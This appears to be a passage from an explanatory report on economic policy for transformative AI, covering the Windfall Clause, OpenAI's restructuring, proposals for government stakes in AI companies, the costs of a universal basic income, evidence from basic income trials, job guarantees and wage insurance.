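Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach the opposite conclusion about the race. In their model, companies compete to build transformative AI first, and each chooses how much care to take, with more care slowing its progress. The winner's level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. The model also rates how much companies mind losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). When companies know each other's abilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second-best company divided by this rating, up to a maximum of 1.

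With a lead of 0.3 and a dislike of losing of 0.6, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If winning is worth 1, the winner's expected payoff is 0.5 and the loser's is 0.2.

If both companies promise to donate half the prize to causes they value 80 percent as much as winning it themselves, losing becomes less bad, because the loser also values the donations. In the model, the winner's safety rises to 0.9. The winner can expect 0.81 and the loser 0.54, so signing leaves both better off. In a typical case with two companies, Bova and colleagues find that each gains even from pledging the whole prize, as long as it values the donations at least 60 percent as much as keeping the money. The gains are greatest when the race is most dangerous.

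The result depends on every competitor signing, because the model's clause takes effect only then. Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner keeps its promise and winners and losers value the donations equally. If the winner chose the charities, the losers would value the donations less, and much of the effect would disappear. The model therefore supports a clause with independent distributors, but gives little support to one that lets the winner direct the money.

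### From OpenAI's profit cap to ordinary shares

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe said in 2019 that reactions were generally positive when the team informally pitched the idea at a few places. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report, which listed an OpenAI email address for O'Keefe.

OpenAI also came closest to adopting something similar. The structure it set up in 2019 capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and gave investors ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board. It received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth around $130 billion,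 and a right to more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Under the old rules, a first-round investor whose $10 million grew 500-fold would have kept $1 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the other $4 billion. Now the investor keeps all $5 billion and the foundation relies on its own shares. The foundation probably does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful, because few investors would have reached the cap. If OpenAI makes the enormous profits the cap was meant for, the foundation is likely to receive a smaller part of them.

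### Sovereign wealth funds and individual accounts

A government that owns shares in a company receives part of the profits, whether or not they amount to a windfall. Korinek and Lockwood value this as insurance because the shares should pay most if AI takes over the economy and wage tax revenue collapses.

The government already has something like a share in every profitable company, because it taxes the profits. Of each $100 in US profit, the 21 percent corporate tax takes $21. A 5 percent shareholding would add about $4 of the remaining $79, roughly as much as raising the tax rate to 25 percent. Dynan and colleagues give several reasons why shares might still be better. Congress can cut a tax with a narrow majority, but giving up shares would face more legal and political obstacles. Companies work hard to avoid tax, often to pay their shareholders more, and the public would be one of those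 shareholders. People might also see dividends as income they had earned.

The drawbacks depend on how the government gets the shares and who manages them. If it borrows to buy them, it loses money if they return less than the interest on the debt. It could instead require companies to pay a one-time tax in shares, but a tax on AI companies alone would need a definition of an AI company. A fund that bought only publicly traded shares could miss much of AI companies' growth, which often happens before they go public. Buying earlier would mean picking start-ups and taking some embarrassing losses. Dynan and colleagues also warn that politicians might use the fund to favor certain industries or enrich themselves, and that rules against this could weaken over time.

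The government could also put shares into an account for each person. If people could sell the shares freely, they would feel like real owners, but some would sell too early or invest badly. Barring sales until old age would make the money safer, but the accounts would feel more like another government pension. Neither arrangement guarantees that ownership stays widely spread, because people may sell their shares to the rich if they are allowed to, and the government will still make the decisions if they are not.

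Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could start with small purchases through a sovereign wealth fund and expand them if capital's share of income grows. Congress could also pass a law now to trigger purchases once that share reaches a set level. Starting early makes sense if AI stocks are going to rise a lot, though investors who expect this have already pushed up prices.

### What companies and politicians proposed in 2026

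Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* described a reported offer by OpenAI of 1 to 5 percent of the company to start a "Public Wealth Fund" that would share its returns with citizens. In early June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), which described Anthropic as not taking part in the plan. Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) reported that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting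 that all the leading AI companies give 5 percent, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026).

At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, enough for a single payment of about $125 to each American. Half the company would be enough for about $1,250 each. OpenAI's foundation received a share about five times as large as the 5 percent the government would get.

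A 5 percent shareholding would still give the public more than the Windfall Clause in most situations. Five percent of Nvidia's current profit would be $13 billion a year, nearly ten times what Nvidia would owe under the clause. The clause pays more only when a company's profit passes about 1.3 percent of world GDP, or $1.6 trillion a year. At 2 percent of world GDP, it pays twice as much as the shares. The US fund would pay Americans, while the clause could pay anyone.

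Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the problem of a government that both regulates a company and profits from it. Non-voting shares would limit officials' power over the company, but the government would still lose money whenever a safety rule reduced the company's value. AI companies may see that as an advantage. Ethan Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

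## Paying everyone a basic income

Wages spread income widely because nearly everyone has some labor to sell. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that each person has exactly one brain, whereas capital can accumulate without limit and pass from parents to children. They put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of public stocks, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything.

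If AGI made labor nearly worthless, people without capital would have almost no income, however much the economy produced. They would need money from a source other than wages, and a universal basic income (UBI) is the most direct way to provide it. It is harder to work out how large the payment could be and who would fund it.

### Who proposes it and how they would fund it

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested funding a UBI through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He would do this only if AI permanently lowered the demand for labor. Before that, he would try wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs.

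Amodei doesn't give a tax rate or the size of the payment. AI companies' current profits would fund only a small basic income. If the government took everything Nvidia earns, about $261 billion a year at its latest rate, it could pay each American about $770 a year. Amodei's proposal relies on fast growth to create a much larger tax base.

Korinek and Lockwood would pay everyone the same amount and raise most of the money from a consumption tax. Suppose two people live off their capital, one with $90,000 a year to spend and the other with $10,000. A 100 percent consumption tax doubles prices, and the government splits the revenue equally between them. Measured at the old prices, the richer person now consumes $70,000 worth of goods and the poorer one $30,000. With a tax of 900 percent, they would consume $54,000 and $46,000. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labor, the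 government can keep raising the tax to bring consumption as close to equal as it likes without discouraging saving. Tax evasion would force a real government to stop at a much lower rate.

### What $15,000 a year would cost

Dynan and colleagues consider a UBI of $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person. Paying it to 340 million Americans would cost about $5.1 trillion a year, or 16 percent of GDP. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest.

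At today's tax rates, growth from AI would cover only part of the cost of a UBI. In their most disruptive scenario, GDP after 30 years is 35 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. A 15 percent tax on that income, the rate Dynan and colleagues assume, would raise about 5 percent of the GDP the country would have had without AI (0.15 × 35). A UBI that kept pace with that GDP would still cost 16 percent of it, so the tax rate on the extra income would have to be about 46 percent to cover the full cost (16 ÷ 35).

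The rate depends heavily on how fast the payment grows:

| The UBI grows in line with | Cost after 30 years, as a share of GDP without AI | Tax rate needed on the extra income |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 10% | 29% |
| GDP without AI | 16% | 46% |
| GDP with AI | 22% | 62% |

The first row assumes that the economy without AI would grow by 1.5 percent a year after inflation. All three rows assume a constant population and leave existing benefits in place. Paying only adults would cut the cost by about a fifth. But the table assumes that all the tax from AI growth goes to the UBI. In the projections, the first 15 percent already goes to holding down federal debt, so a government that wanted both would need a rate of about 61 percent in the middle row.

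The biggest simplification is that nobody responds to the higher tax. If the tax discouraged so much investment that AI added 25 percent to GDP instead of 35, the rate in the middle row would have to rise from 46 to 64 percent, which could discourage investment further. AGI could also add far more to output than in this scenario. If it doubled GDP, a tax of 16 percent on the extra income would pay for the same UBI.

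A consumption tax could fund the payment today. The payment would equal 16 percent of income, and consumption is about two-thirds of income, so the tax rate would be 24 percent, on top of existing taxes. Most people would both pay the tax and receive the payment, so someone who spent $62,500 a year before tax, the national average on these figures, would break even, and anyone who spent less would gain. People with no other income would pay the tax too, so their $15,000 would buy only what about $12,100 buys now.

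### Funding it with a tax on capital

Growiec and colleagues examine how a UBI affects inequality as AI takes over more work. In their model, production needs physical capital, such as computers and robots, and instructions for operating it, which come from people or AI. Once AI can give all the instructions, they become plentiful and the machines become the scarce input, so almost all income goes to the machines' owners.

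They find that a UBI alone leaves inequality unchanged, partly because they measure inequality by variance, which depends on the gaps between incomes. If two people have $20,000 and $100,000 and each receives another $10,000, the gap is still $80,000. But the richer person now has less than four times as much as the poorer one, down from five times, which most people would consider some improvement.

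A tax on capital narrows the gap itself. If both incomes come from capital, a 50 percent tax takes $10,000 from one person and $50,000 from the other, and the government returns $30,000 to each. They end up with $40,000 and $80,000, which halves the gap. In general, a tax at rate τ multiplies the gap by 1 − τ and the variance by (1 − τ)².

Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how people decide what to save and invest, so under this formula a 100 percent tax would make everyone equal without any economic loss. Their model shows which taxes reduce inequality but can't be used to find the best rate. Like Trammell and Patel, they think a capital tax would often need international cooperation.

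A tax on AI services, such as a token tax, could reduce inequality even more at first, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. But as income shifts from AI software to the machines it runs on, the tax would raise less and less revenue relative to the size of the economy.

Growiec and colleagues also find that the UBI must rise with capital income to keep inequality down. If capital income grew by 5 percent a year after inflation and the UBI rose only with prices, the ratio of the UBI to capital income would fall by more than three quarters in 30 years. Owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a UBI that rises only with prices. Giving people shares instead avoids this problem because dividends grow with profits, though Growiec and colleagues would forbid people to sell the shares.

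### What people did with the money

OpenAI's Sam Altman has long argued that AI may make a basic income necessary. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments for the most informative American trial, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. The research organization OpenResearch helped run the trial.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,000 low-income people to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent.

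The people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut back by about as much. The share of recipients in the labor market was 4.1 percentage points lower, and their own yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 lower. Households earned about 29 cents less for every dollar they received.

Supporters of a UBI often hope it will let people hold out for a better job, retrain or start a business. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality, no significant effect on degrees and no clear increase in new businesses. Recipients spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second year it had returned to the control group's level.

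Other American pilots have found less effect on work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. Across the 30 randomized trials with published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of them gave money to 500 people or more, and a small trial can easily show a gain or a loss by chance. The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than most because it was large, lasted three years and got survey answers from 96 percent of participants at the end.

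In 2017 and 2018, Finland replaced the minimum unemployment benefit of 2,000 people with €560 a month, according to *Removing Welfare Traps*, a study of the trial. Recipients who stayed out of work had no more money than before, but recipients no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the €560 if they found one. The trial therefore tested whether people work more when they don't lose their benefit by working.

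Finland's basic income experiment had a small effect on employment. It made no difference in the first year, according to the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results*. From November 2017 to October 2018, recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the control group, according to Finland Toolbox's *Finland's Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018*. Finland changed its rules for unemployed people in 2018, which may explain part of that difference. Recipients were also more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain than the control group, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020).

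Alaska has the closest thing to a permanent UBI. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund it built from oil revenue. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. The dividend had no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Employment probably held up partly because Alaskans spent the money locally, which created jobs. A trial that pays a few people in each town could not detect this effect. But the dividend is small. In 2019 it was $1,606, about a ninth of a $15,000 UBI.

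These results provide little evidence about life after AGI. The American and Finnish trials paid people for only two or three years, so they had little reason to give up a career. Everyone could still look for work, and most of the OpenResearch households had wages as well as the payments. After AGI, $1,000 a month might be a person's only income. None of the three schemes raised taxes to fund the payments, whereas a national UBI would have to.

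The finding that recipients work somewhat less would also matter less. Today, when people work less, the economy loses their output and the government loses tax revenue. Dynan and colleagues note that policymakers might not mind some people choosing not to work if there were too few jobs for everyone who wanted one.

### Would the poorest lose?

Abolishing existing benefits could make a UBI affordable, but it could also hurt the people who depend on them. A 2019 review by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein found that, compared with existing benefits, a UBI would send a much larger share of the money to households with no children, elderly or disabled members, and more of it to the middle class than to the poor. If a UBI of $15,000 a year replaced Social Security retirement benefits, the average retiree would lose more than a third of their government pension.

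A government could avoid this by keeping the larger benefits and adding the UBI only where it left people better off, but the government would then save less money. The objection also weakens as AI displaces more people. Directing benefits to the poor saves a lot when most people can live on their wages. If most people had no wages, a means test would exclude few of them, and the government might as well pay everyone and recover the money from the rich through taxes, although disabled people would still need more than others.

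### Work, purpose and guaranteed jobs

Many people value work for more than the pay. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Bharat Ramamurti reported in 2025, 67 percent thought a future in which robots did almost every job would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job, 31 percent chose a UBI, 6 percent wanted no general help from the government, and 24 percent were unsure.

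Amodei agrees that meaning and purpose matter more than income in the end, though he doubts that policy can supply them directly. He is optimistic because people still devote their lives to chess, which machines play better. This example is encouraging for people with a passion, but less so for those who valued their job mainly for its routine and company.

Dynan and colleagues cite two studies that help explain what people miss when they don't work. In an experiment in a refugee camp, a job improved people's well-being more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. In Germany, long-term unemployed people became much happier when they reached retirement, while people who retired from a job did not. The researchers' explanation was that nobody expects a retired person to work. If that is right, some of the harm of unemployment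 comes from breaking a social norm, which could fade if few people had jobs.

A government could instead offer public jobs, which the survey's respondents preferred. In the 1930s the US Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people out of a labor force of 50 million. The same share today would be about 10 million, roughly the number who lose work in Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario. At $30,000 each, their wages would total $300 billion a year, about 6 percent of the cost of the UBI. But if AGI replaced the whole labor force of 170 million, guaranteeing jobs at that wage would cost as much as the UBI, before paying for supervisors or equipment.

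The jobs would also have to be worth doing. Construction now takes more skill and machinery than it did in the 1930s, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead, which many families want but cannot afford. They expect demand for human care to stay high even as machines provide more care. But good care depends on people who want to provide it, and there is no reason to think everyone who lost an office job would want to.

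A related idea is to pay a basic income only to people who work. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs, as summarized by Korinek and Lockwood, found that this makes sense if work benefits others, for instance by keeping society connected and politically stable, or if it benefits workers in ways they fail to foresee, such as by giving their days structure. Otherwise, people are better off choosing for themselves whether to work, since those who enjoy it will do it anyway.

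The refugees who were willing to work for nothing clearly knew that work was good for them. Their choice is a reason to make jobs available, but not to take money from people who decline them. The case for a work requirement rests mostly on the benefits to others, which would have to be large to justify making people do work that a machine could do better.

### Cheaper help while most people still have jobs

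A UBI is an expensive way to deal with milder disruption. In Dynan and colleagues' third scenario, AI leaves about 3 million more Americans without work at any one time, although new jobs keep appearing. Paying each of them $15,000 a year would cost $45 billion, less than 1 percent of the cost of paying everyone the same amount.

Unemployment insurance already does part of what a basic income would do. It generally replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, and officials don't have to decide whether AI caused the layoff. But 26 weeks may be too short for someone whose occupation is shrinking, and many gig workers are not covered. Longer benefits would give people time to retrain, but people tend to search less hard for a job until their benefits are about to run out.

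Unemployment insurance stops when a person finds work, even if the new job pays much less. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay. A US program for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Research that Dynan and colleagues cite found that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. Congress let the program lapse, and it is closed to anyone who lost a job after June 2022.

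Wage insurance can seem unfair, because two people doing the same job for the same pay may receive different amounts. A more basic problem is that it helps only people who find another job. It suits a period in which AI changes which jobs exist, but it would be useless if AGI left almost no jobs.

Anthropic would therefore scale the response to the level of unemployment. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy plan published alongside Amodei's essay, recommends wage insurance and training grants if unemployment is around 5 percent, and expanded unemployment insurance if it reaches 10 percent. A basic income is one of several options if unemployment rises to unprecedented levels.

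Unemployment is a poor trigger on its own, however, because it counts only people who are looking for work and could miss most of those who have lost it. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, the unemployment rate rises by 2 percentage points, while the share of adults in the labor force falls by 4. Anthropic recommends also watching that share, wages and labor's share of national income.
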